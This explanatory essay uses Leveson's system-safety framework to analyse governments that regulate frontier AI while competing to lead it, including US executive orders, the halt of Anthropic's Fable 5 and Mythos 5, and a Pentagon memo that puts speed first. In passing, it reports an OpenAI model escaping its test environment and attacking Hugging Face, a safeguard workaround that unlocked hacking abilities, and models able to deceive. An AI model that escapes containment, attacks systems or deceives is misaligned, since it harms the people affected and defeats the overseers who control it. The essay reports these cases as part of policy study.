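# Governments that regulate frontier AI while racing to lead it

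## Controllers, goals and the place of governments in AI safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. Governments in the countries where these companies work tend to have two goals. One is to prevent the models from doing serious harm, and in particular to avoid loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The other, the competitiveness goal, is for their own industry to lead, or at least not to fall behind a rival state's. Many decisions serve both goals. When an action serves one but sets back the other, the government has a goal conflict, and no authority above the state can order it to put safety first.

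Engineers have encountered conflicts of this kind in aircraft, chemical plants and waterworks, and system safety engineering has terms for them. The discipline grew out of American military aerospace work in the 1950s. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later revised its explanation of why accidents happen, first in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and then at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

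### Safety as a matter of control

Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be judged from the reliability of its parts. She is objecting to the older explanation of accidents as chains of failures, in which a part breaks and sets off a series of events that ends with someone hurt. On that view, making the parts more reliable makes the system safer. An engineer can work out how often a valve will stick by studying the valve, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

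In a handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe accidents in which no component failed. In one, a rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, its movement triggered the devices as designed, and nobody could drive the cars off in port until enough tow trucks arrived.

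Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Its most basic concept is the safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold whatever other goals people are pursuing. At the Bhopal chemical plant in India, for instance, one constraint was that methyl isocyanate must never come into contact with water. Accidents happen when the controls that should enforce such constraints are inadequate. Controllers do much of this enforcement. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies the approach to AI, uses the term "controller" for an algorithm, a person or an organisation. A controller may control a machine or another controller.

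Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that any controller has to meet:

- **Goal.** It must have something to achieve or maintain.
- **Action.** It must be able to change the state of the process.
- **Observation.** It must be able to find out what state the process is in.
- **Model.** It must hold a picture of the process: how things stand now, and how they change.

A thermostat controls a room's temperature with a set temperature, a switch for the heater, a sensor, and a stored value for the room's current temperature. A ministry needs the same four things to regulate an industry, but its picture of the industry (its process model) is much harder to keep up to date. Many accidents begin with an error in the process model. As the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and jolted the landing sensors. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the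 engines 40 metres above the surface. The goal was sound and the engines worked as commanded, but the software's process model wrongly showed that the spacecraft had landed.

A control action is whatever a controller does to the level below it, such as a command, a rule, an approval or a grant of money. Leveson lists four ways in which it can be unsafe. The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard. It fails to give one that safety requires. It gives the right command too early or too late. Or it stops too soon, or carries on too long. A medicines regulator could manage all four with a single drug: by approving it although it does harm, by issuing no warning, by issuing the warning after most patients have finished the course, and by ending the follow-up while side effects are still appearing. (Sometimes the order is sound and the level below ignores it, which Leveson counts separately.)

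### The ladder and its top rung

Controllers come in layers, as in Leveson's diagram of a regulated American industry such as air transport. Congress and the legislatures are at the top, followed by regulatory agencies, which share their layer with industry associations, unions, insurers and courts. Below them are company management, then project or operations managers, and finally the people and machines that run the physical process. Laws, standards, certificates and penalties pass down through the layers, while reports, hearings, lobbying and news of accidents pass up. Leveson draws the layers twice, once for development and once for operation, because neither the manufacturer of an aircraft nor the airline can keep it safe alone.

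Leveson writes that each controller is itself controlled by a higher one. In the diagram, this is true at every level except the top. A legislature receives information from below, some of it lobbying, but the diagram includes nothing that would correct a legislature with the wrong priorities. It omits voters, who might do so.

Leveson puts legislatures at the top of her control structure, but she says there is "no implication that government regulation is required for safety". She requires that responsibility sit in suitable places throughout the system. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, do most of the safety work in their industry, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, checks that they do it. She would rather have company managers take responsibility, because they directly control the design, and have government step in where companies are unwilling or unable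 to. That exception is large when an industry is in a hurry. Leaving work to the lower levels is also practical, because standards can take years to write and the technology may have moved on by then.

### How a second goal gets in

A goal conflict is a reason a controller might commit any of the four types of unsafe action, not a separate type. In STAMP, a controller's goal is the set of safety constraints it must enforce, so analysts have to account for anything else the controller wants in another part of the analysis.

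Conflicting goals can affect the procedure a controller uses to make decisions. In August 2006 an airliner crashed after taking off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. Leveson recounts that senior managers had earlier ordered the airport's air traffic control managers to cut the control tower's budget and to staff the tower and radar positions separately. The local managers could not do both, so they kept to the budget and did not add the extra staff. They had no effective way to report the conflict, and the senior managers never learned of it. Leveson recommends a written safety policy in which management can "clearly define the priority between conflicting goals". She argues that when managers don't state the priority, their staff conclude that they may sacrifice safety for other goals.

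A second goal can also affect what a controller finds out. Engineers on NASA's space shuttle identified falling debris as a hazard during development. Under budget and schedule pressure, the programme later weakened its safety standards, in part by reopening hazard analyses only when the design changed. Foam coming off the fuel tank in flight was not a design change, so it did not trigger a new analysis, and in 2003 foam destroyed the shuttle *Columbia*.

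NASA was also under pressure to launch, because it had to justify the cost of human spaceflight to the rest of the government and more flights strengthened its case for funding. Managers received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline. Leveson draws this as a loop in which each successful launch raised expectations, higher expectations raised the pressure, and safety work lost priority because it kept finding problems that delayed launches. For a while there were no accidents, and people took this as evidence that the cuts had done no harm.

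Leveson does not settle how to classify such pressure. An analyst could list values as one more input to the controller, but she thinks this oversimplifies their role and origin, and she calls a full classification premature. Her method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), at least records such pressure separately. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the analyst records four things for each component: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the contextual reasons for its behaviour, and the flaws in its model. A government's wish to win a race would be one of the contextual reasons.

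In her chapter on management, Leveson calls the conflict between safety and other goals a "myth" and the belief in it totally wrong, because accidents ruin the organisations that have them. Her evidence includes a manufacturer that redesigned work on its power presses to keep hands out of danger, expected to lose output, and gained between 5 and 15 per cent. She also cites the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 and had not lost a boat by the time she wrote. She suggests that conflicts that seem real in the short term may not exist over the long term.

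In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that safety and performance goals often conflict, and that people will not always put safety first "unless there are safeguards to require this". On an aircraft carrier in peacetime, for example, the crew can cancel flying in bad weather and lose little, so safety and the mission coincide. In war, the ship serves a larger plan in which speed matters, and the safety of the crew, the aircraft or even the carrier may no longer come first.

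The two positions are more compatible than they seem when we consider who is harmed by accidents and when the benefits of care arrive. The Navy and the press manufacturer were harmed by their own accidents, and they lasted long enough to benefit from being careful. A controller has much less reason to act on a long-term argument for care if it expects to lose to a rival before the benefits arrive, or if its accidents mostly harm other people.

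### Walkerton, 2000

Leveson devotes an appendix of her book to the contamination of drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, Canada, an accident in which a government played a large part. In May 2000 about half of the town's 4,800 people fell ill, and seven died. Heavy rain had carried bacteria, mainly a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, from farm manure into Well 5, a shallow well in porous rock. Stan Koebel, who managed the town's water utility, and his brother Frank, its foreman, used too little chlorine, skipped the daily checks and made up the figures. Some of the utility's bad practices went back twenty years. On 17 May a laboratory told Stan Koebel that the water contained *E. coli*. He hid this from health officials who asked him about the water, and on his word they assured the public that it was safe. On 21 May the local health unit told residents to boil their water.

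At the official inquiry, representatives of the provincial government argued that Koebel and his utility were solely responsible. Leveson thinks that conclusion is reasonable for assigning blame but useless for preventing the next case.

Ontario's provincial government regulated drinking water. In 1995 voters elected a Conservative government that wanted to cut spending and regulation, and it set up a Red Tape Commission to reduce reporting requirements. The environment ministry lost 42 per cent of its budget and 900 of the 2,400 staff who did its monitoring, testing, inspection and enforcement, though some budget cuts had begun before the election. In 1996 the province closed its own water laboratories and left testing to private ones. By 1997 it had also shut down the ministry's programme for monitoring drinking water across Ontario.

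A guideline directed laboratories to report unsafe water to the ministry and to the local medical officer. This was enough while the government owned the laboratories. The private laboratory that found *E. coli* in May 2000 had never heard of the guideline, regarded test results as confidential, and told only its client, Koebel. The health ministry had asked in 1997 for a law requiring such reports, but the environment ministry had declined. Leveson attributes the failure to legislate partly to the anti-regulatory mood and the Red Tape Commission, which discouraged anyone from proposing new legal duties.

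The province's conduct included three of the four types of unsafe action. It never made reporting compulsory, though safety required it. It privatised the testing without that safeguard, although Leveson says that privatisation alone did not make the water less safe. It also ended the monitoring programme while the hazard remained.

The province's ombudsman, auditor, environmental commissioner and own officials had all warned it. In January 2000, environment ministry staff reported that nothing any longer ensured that the ministry would hear of bad test results. The government ignored the report. It did act on a 1997 memo in which senior officials warned that cutbacks had left the ministry open to negligence lawsuits if an accident happened. It responded with a law that, among other things, stopped people from suing over a minister's failure to apply environmental rules. Courts are among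 the controls in Leveson's diagram, so a controller near the top had removed one of the controls on itself. The inquiry found evidence that senior figures had considered the risks manageable, but no evidence that they had properly assessed them.

Budget cuts explain only part of the failure. The ministry had approved Well 5 in 1979 without special conditions, although it knew that surface water could contaminate the well, and it failed to apply its stricter rules of the early 1990s to existing wells. Its inspectors missed the utility's false records both before and after the deepest cuts. Leveson writes that without regulation, oversight and enforcement, operating practices tend to drift so as to "optimize a variety of goals that conflict with safety", and she names budgets, smaller government and less red tape as the goals in this case. She does not accuse ministers of knowingly trading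 lives for savings. The record is consistent with people pursuing another goal and no longer paying attention to safety.

The Canadian federal government had left water quality mainly to the provinces and issued them guidelines. The inquiry rejected the province's version of events and recommended a Safe Drinking Water Act, enforceable regulations in place of guidelines, compulsory training for operators and enough money for the ministry to do its work. But the inquiry could only recommend these changes, and the provincial government that had removed the controls would have to restore them. According to Leveson, most of the recommendations had still not been carried out by 2003, while the Koebel brothers had been arrested. Her account ends that year, so it doesn't cover what Ontario did later.

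### The same ladder for frontier AI

Engineers can also apply this kind of reasoning before anything has gone wrong. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, has four steps. The analyst identifies the losses and hazards to prevent, draws the control structure, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out scenarios that would lead a controller to take them.

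Researchers have only recently begun to use the method on frontier AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that, as with the Washington ferry, each AI system might operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives safety constraints by inverting hazards. One constraint is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the real capabilities of the model in use. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

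A developer can meet that constraint only if somebody gives it the time, the money and a reason to, which takes the analysis up the ladder. Fitted to frontier AI, Leveson's structure looks roughly like this:

| Controller | How it acts on the level below | How it learns what is happening there |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature and executive | Laws, budgets, appointments, subsidies, public contracts | Agency reports, hearings, lobbying, accidents |
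| Regulators and state testing bodies | Standards, approvals, inspections, penalties | Test results, incident reports, whistleblowers |
| Frontier developers | Training, safeguards, decisions to release or withdraw a model | Evaluations, monitoring of use, concerns from staff |

Countries differ in how many institutions they have between the executive and AI developers. Where there are few, the executive deals with developers directly, and the same office may both impose a safety requirement and encourage developers to go faster, much as the managers above the Lexington tower did.

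Another limit of the table is that it covers only one country. Other states have their own control hierarchies, with their own developers at the bottom. The states are parallel controllers, and none commands the others. Leveson discusses controllers that share a process or a border, citing the accident researcher Jacques Leplat, who thought accidents were most likely in those places. At one steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. A study of the steel industry found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where activities overlapped, although these areas accounted for a small part of the work. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an automatic onboard warning system and a controller on the ground gave contradictory advice.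 One crew followed the warning system and the other followed the controller, and they would have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source.

When a state regulating frontier AI fails to control a model, the harm can spread to other countries. How cautious a government thinks it can be also depends on what it believes about its rival's developers, whom it has no right to inspect.

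The comparison does not extend to the remedy, because states have no common manager. When departments in a factory get in each other's way, there is a common manager somewhere above them, and the trouble grows with the number of levels in between. Leveson and Thomas describe what would happen in aviation without such a manager. If every airline chose its own routes and times, they might all try to land at Chicago or Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control prevents this by giving orders to all of them.

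## How two goals in one government lead to unsafe decisions

Each government therefore has to reconcile its two goals by itself, and STPA can help an analyst find decisions where the government may fail to do so. The hazard here is that a frontier developer trains or releases a dangerous AI system without adequate safeguards. As with Walkerton's well, a hazard does not have to lead to a loss straight away.

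A national government has five main control actions that can prevent this hazard or help to bring it about. It can:

- require developers to test their models and report incidents
- approve or block a release
- order a halt to training, or to a service that is already running
- fund developers and buy from them
- override rules made at lower levels of government.

These powers usually belong to different offices. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, published on a personal website, divides the US government into six controllers and the Chinese government into three. The US controllers include Congress, the export control bureau and the national security agencies. A conflict between a government's goals can therefore look like a dispute between departments, with one arguing for tests and another for speed. Whoever has authority over both, usually the head of government,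 has to settle it.

### Safety as a weight and as a constraint

A government can put a value on each goal and choose the action with the best total. Or it can apply a safety constraint, which means first ruling out every action that is too dangerous and then competing as hard as it likes with what remains. A small example with illustrative figures shows why the choice matters. Nobody has measured real figures of this kind.

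Suppose a developer has trained a model, and the government must decide how long to test it before release. Without testing, the chance of a serious accident is 10 per cent. Three months of testing reduces it to 5 per cent, and six months to 2.5 per cent. An accident does 100 units of harm. Each month of delay does *c* units of harm, because a rival gains ground. The expected total harm is the accident risk times 100, plus *c* times the number of months.

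| Months of testing | Accident risk | Expected total cost | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5% | 5 + 3*c* | 5.9 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 2.5 + 6*c* | 4.3 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| **Cheapest choice** | | | 6 months | 3 months | no testing |
| **Choice if risk must stay under 3%** | | | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

When *c*, which reflects how much the government thinks it loses by waiting, is 0.3, the government tests for six months. It cuts testing to three months when *c* passes about 0.83 and to none at about 1.67. When *c* is 2, it therefore does not test at all and accepts four times the risk it accepted at 0.3, although the AI model is equally dangerous in each case. A rule that the risk must stay under 3 per cent would require six months of testing whatever the value of *c*.

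At *c* = 2, the six months of testing that the rule requires cost 14.5 units, compared with 10 for no testing, so an economist could fairly say that the rule wastes 4.5 units. Valuing an accident at more than 240 instead of 100 would also lead to six months of testing, without any rule. If governments knew the true figures and counted all of the harm, placing a high enough value on avoiding accidents would have the same effect as limiting risk.

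Governments don't know the figures, and their errors probably lean towards less testing. Developers are best placed to estimate *c*, but they profit from an early release. A government may also count only the harm to its own country. If half the harm from an accident falls abroad, the government counts a loss of 50, and at *c* = 1 the amount of testing that minimizes its total loss drops from three months to none.

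The rival's behaviour also matters. Suppose two governments both start at *c* = 1 and test for three months. If one stops testing, the other loses more by waiting, so its *c* rises to 2 and it stops too. Neither has gained on the other, and each now runs a 10 per cent risk instead of 5.

A limit on risk works only if the government can tell what the risk is. If officials believe that the three risks are 4, 2 and 1 per cent when they are really 10, 5 and 2.5, three months of testing will seem to meet the 3 per cent limit, but the true risk will be 5 per cent. The limit is also a policy choice, so a government that fears it is losing the race may raise it. Delay may even increase the danger if a less careful rival gets there first, in which case part of *c* belongs on the safety side of the calculation.

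### Candidates from 2025 and 2026

The same control action can be safe in one context and unsafe in another, so the decisions in this table are only potentially unsafe. The last column gives the condition under which each would contribute to the hazard.

| Type of unsafe action | Decision | Unsafe if |
|---|---|---|
| Given, and leads to the hazard | US order of December 2025 against state AI laws | no national rule replaces the laws it removes |
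| Given, and leads to the hazard | Pentagon instruction of January 2026 to field new models within 30 days of release | units rely on a model before anyone has found its faults |
| Given, and leads to the hazard | Chinese approval of AI services after tests that centre on content | a model has dangerous abilities that such tests miss |
| Not given | US order of June 2026, which leaves testing before release voluntary | the developer of a dangerous model declines |
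| Not given | No British law on frontier developers | developers stop cooperating of their own accord |
| Given too late | US halt to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after release | attackers could use the models in those three days |
| Given too late | EU postponement of high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 | harmful systems come into use in the meantime |
| Stopped too soon | US repeal of reporting duties in January 2025 | the government misses a danger that a report would have revealed |
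| Stopped too soon | End of the halt to Fable 5 after 18 days | the flaw that prompted the halt remained |

The earliest of these is the repeal of America's basic safety reporting duties for AI companies. President Biden had imposed them by executive order, which President Trump rescinded as one of his first acts in office. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an essay disputing the idea of a race with China, describes that idea as central to the administration's turn against regulation, including its AI Action Plan six months later. The repeal also removed a source of feedback, so officials are more likely to underestimate the risk.

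The government still gets some feedback from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that developers choose to share. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) notes that CAISI's experts may not have access to the classified information that would help them judge the risks.

States had begun to fill the gap with their own laws. The head of a technology trade body, quoted in Homeland Security Newswire, called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation "important in the race against China". The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December Trump signed an order on federal preemption, the overriding of state law by national policy. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) traces the June 2026 order back to it. Removing state laws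 before Congress has passed anything to replace them is dangerous, even though one national rule may well be safer than fifty different ones.

The European Union's delay of some AI rules is weaker evidence than it seems that competing goals lead to unsafe decisions. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. These systems have little to do with frontier models, and the European Commission had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards were not ready. The EU kept to its timetable for frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from them, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Most of the companies subject to these powers are American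 or Chinese, so using them does fairly little harm to Europe's own industry.

The British government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek legislation to regulate developers of the most powerful AI models, but two years later it had not introduced a bill. Its AI Security Institute does test frontier models with the developers' consent, and was among the bodies that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

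China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers an influential generative AI service to the public. The rules require regulators to give development and security equal emphasis, but they don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. They also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they do little about the hazards of training.

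### The order Trump put off

These decisions don't prove that a competitiveness goal drove them. A government might also cut back on safety because companies lobbied for it, because officials thought the risk was low, or because they correctly judged that the safeguard's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. An executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026 is a good test case because reporters recorded much of what people said about it.

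The order followed the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. The order would have let developers voluntarily give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Officials had quarrelled for weeks over who should test the models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the plan to the approval of medicines, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

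The White House called off the signing ceremony for an executive order on AI about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already in the air. Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) quotes the president's explanation that the country was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

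Those words are consistent with a goal conflict, but there is also evidence for the other explanations. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, telephoned him that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, also called. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Even Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), who favour the order in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concede that 90 days is a significant delay in a fast-moving race, and that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one. They also doubt that CAISI has the resources to review every model that might be submitted in a 90-day window, because companies had recently released six in three months.

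Trump's next decision helps to separate these explanations. On 2 June he signed nearly the same order, with the window cut from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. If Trump had thought the risk negligible, he would have had little reason to sign anything, except perhaps to please the many Republicans who wanted AI testing. If he had treated safety as a constraint, he would have based the window on how long adequate tests take, and the known doubt about the testers was that 90 days might be too short for their workload. The change looks more like a trade-off in which he accepted less testing because waiting had come to seem more harmful.

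Lobbying is better seen as part of this explanation than as an alternative to it. The developers were divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary tests. Opponents of the order needed an argument that would persuade the president, and Sacks warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Lobbyists can appeal to a government's competitiveness goal, and a president can cite it as a respectable reason for a decision he may have wanted to make anyway. We therefore cannot tell from this episode whether he would have signed the first version without competition from China.

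The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is also narrow. The National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based only on how good they are at hacking, so a model that poses a risk of loss of control could fall outside it. The order imposes no duties during training.

### Eighteen days in June

The order disclaimed any power to require licences for new models, but ten days after it was signed, the Commerce Department required one under a different law. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions, to selected users. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes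 to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about the facts. The administration accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Each side had an obvious interest in its own version. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department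 for its factual basis and technical evaluation in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office.

If the administration was right, its halt came three days late, even though the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If Anthropic was right, the halt did little for safety and deprived defenders of a useful tool. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) mentions allied countries whose cyber capabilities suffered from the loss.

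Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for listed American organisations on 26 June, after his department evaluated the risk of it reaching the wrong hands. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judges that the models returned to their previous position. But if Anthropic keeps its promises, the government will get better feedback on the next ones.

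Hostility towards Anthropic might explain why a government would shut down the newest product of one of its leading developers. Lobbying by the AI industry as a whole would not explain it, and neither would a belief that the risk is low. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Kahn had observed in May that officials were scrutinising Mythos more closely than an OpenAI model of nearly equal ability. However, hostility towards Anthropic would not explain why the administration also asked OpenAI in late June to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports.

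Lutnick's explanation was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. If that was the reason, his goals of safety and winning did not conflict, because keeping a hacking tool from a rival serves both. A government with both goals would be expected to be strict when they coincide and lenient when they conflict. The administration behaved roughly this way in May and June, when it shortened a safety test that would have slowed its own companies and then halted a release that might have helped China.

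The stated reason is weaker evidence of motive than it seems, though. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of Lutnick's two legal grounds applies only where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in such countries. He had to cite that risk to use that power, whatever else worried him. The law firm describes the department as using the tools it had available, which were trade controls. A government with no law for stopping an unsafe release will tend to justify its safety decisions by citing its rivals, even when safety is the real concern.

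### Hegseth's memo on speed and alignment

An official's motives are easier to judge when he writes down both goals and ranks them. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, did this in its AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and asked his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

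In terms of the worked example, Hegseth asserts that *c* is high enough to justify going ahead. He acknowledges that going ahead also carries a risk, but he estimates neither risk. His judgement could still be sound, since a military that falls behind may also lose lives, but the memo gives no argument that would let a reader check it.

It is unclear what Hegseth meant by the well-known phrase "imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means that a system's aims match what people intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word, and elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with one another, so he may have meant, partly or wholly, imperfect coordination between offices. An essay in Homeland Security Newswire quotes the sentence with "between humans and AI" in square brackets, but the essay added those words as its own interpretation. When Lutnick announced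 the return of Fable 5, he used "alignment" in yet another sense, saying the government had worked to ensure the model's alignment with American interests.

The rest of the memo makes the ranking clear even without that word. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and tells officials to approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war. The crew of Dulac and colleagues' aircraft carrier face the same trade-off in battle, but Hegseth extends it to a period of competition with no fixed end. He refers to "adversaries" rather than China. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks", so running a test can count as a risk just as skipping one can.

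The memo covers how the military uses AI and does not set rules for developers, so it is good evidence of a goal conflict in the Pentagon and only indirect evidence about the offices that regulate release. But the Pentagon is also a large customer. Hegseth required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", and made it a primary buying criterion that the latest models can be fielded within 30 days of public release. Both terms reward developers for having fewer restrictions and a faster schedule. The label Anthropic received after it refused to drop two of its restrictions shows that the department was also prepared to punish a developer.

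Hegseth also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow the department down. The department must still follow safety rules that Congress has written into law, but officials who have been told to go faster can now waive those that rest only on policy.

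## The view that winning the race is the safe course

In his memo, Hegseth accepts that moving fast carries a safety risk, but he ranks speed above it. Many people who want their country to win the AI race go further. They hold that winning is itself the safe course, and so see little or no conflict between winning and safety. Their reasons differ and lead to different policies. Some believe that a rival's victory is the greater danger and that people exaggerate the danger of AI itself. Others take that danger seriously, and want a lead because a country that is well ahead can slow down to make its systems safe without being overtaken. Still others believe that customers prefer safe products, so a country gains ground by being careful.

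Each belief changes the figures in the worked example on testing, where *c* is the harm done by each month of delay. If the accident risks are half as large as the table shows, a government with *c* = 1 does best not to test. If the country has a long lead, *c* is small, because a few months' delay still leaves it in front. If testing wins customers, *c* may be zero or even negative, and the government loses nothing by testing for six months.

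### Losing to China as the greater danger

The White House published the official American case in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan describes a race for global dominance, in which the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Its first recommendation is to cut regulation. It also calls for research into how models work and for government tests of frontier models, partly because armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. This safety work helps a country use AI, so it doesn't conflict with winning.

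Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules.

A year later, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) collects the replies. Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and called the companies' fears a hoax. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has also dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks suspected an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies already in front. He added that any developer frightened by its own unreleased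 model could slow down without anyone's permission.

Bret Swanson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, makes a fuller argument in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment*. He thinks safety advocates overestimate how much AI can harm people and underestimate its benefits. The models they fear as hacking tools have already found and patched thousands of previously unknown software flaws. When an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders used a Chinese open model to repel it. Swanson also fears a partnership between the government and one or two dominant developers more than the models themselves. In his view, Chinese models have nearly caught up, so a "bureaucratic AI 'safety' mindset" would put trillions of dollars of investment at risk for little protection.

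His examples show that AI can help defenders, but not that defence will keep pace with attack. The Hugging Face case is evidence for both sides of the argument, since the defenders needed a capable model to respond to another that had broken out.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of them, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. This is a difficult question for people who call AI risk overstated. The more powerful they think AI will be, the more it matters who wins, but the harder it is to dismiss loss of control. They can dismiss it if they think AI will be an ordinary technology, but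 then coming second would not be a catastrophe.

Supporters of this view can reply that a technology can be decisive in war and still remain under its owners' control, as nuclear weapons do. That reply depends on AI systems staying controllable as they grow more capable, which is the point in dispute.

The Trump administration seems to dismiss only some of the risks, since it halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over hacking. In September, Trump rejected the idea that AI systems could escape human control, saying, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world."

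### A lead as a reserve of time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously and still wants the United States to win the race. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that AI systems would soon take over AI research and compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. Developers would have to solve the hardest safety problems during that period. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could use part of its lead to spend extra months on alignment. If it were only two months ahead, it would have to choose between doing that extra work and staying ahead. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted developers to guard their secrets far more closely, because a theft could wipe out the lead overnight.

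On this view, the two goals conflict only when AI systems are about to become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Until then, a government that helps its developers is also gaining time to use later for safety.

Amodei wants to start using some of that time now. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day could not act on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers had little to study. Current models can do both. AI has also begun to speed up AI research, and he worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities.

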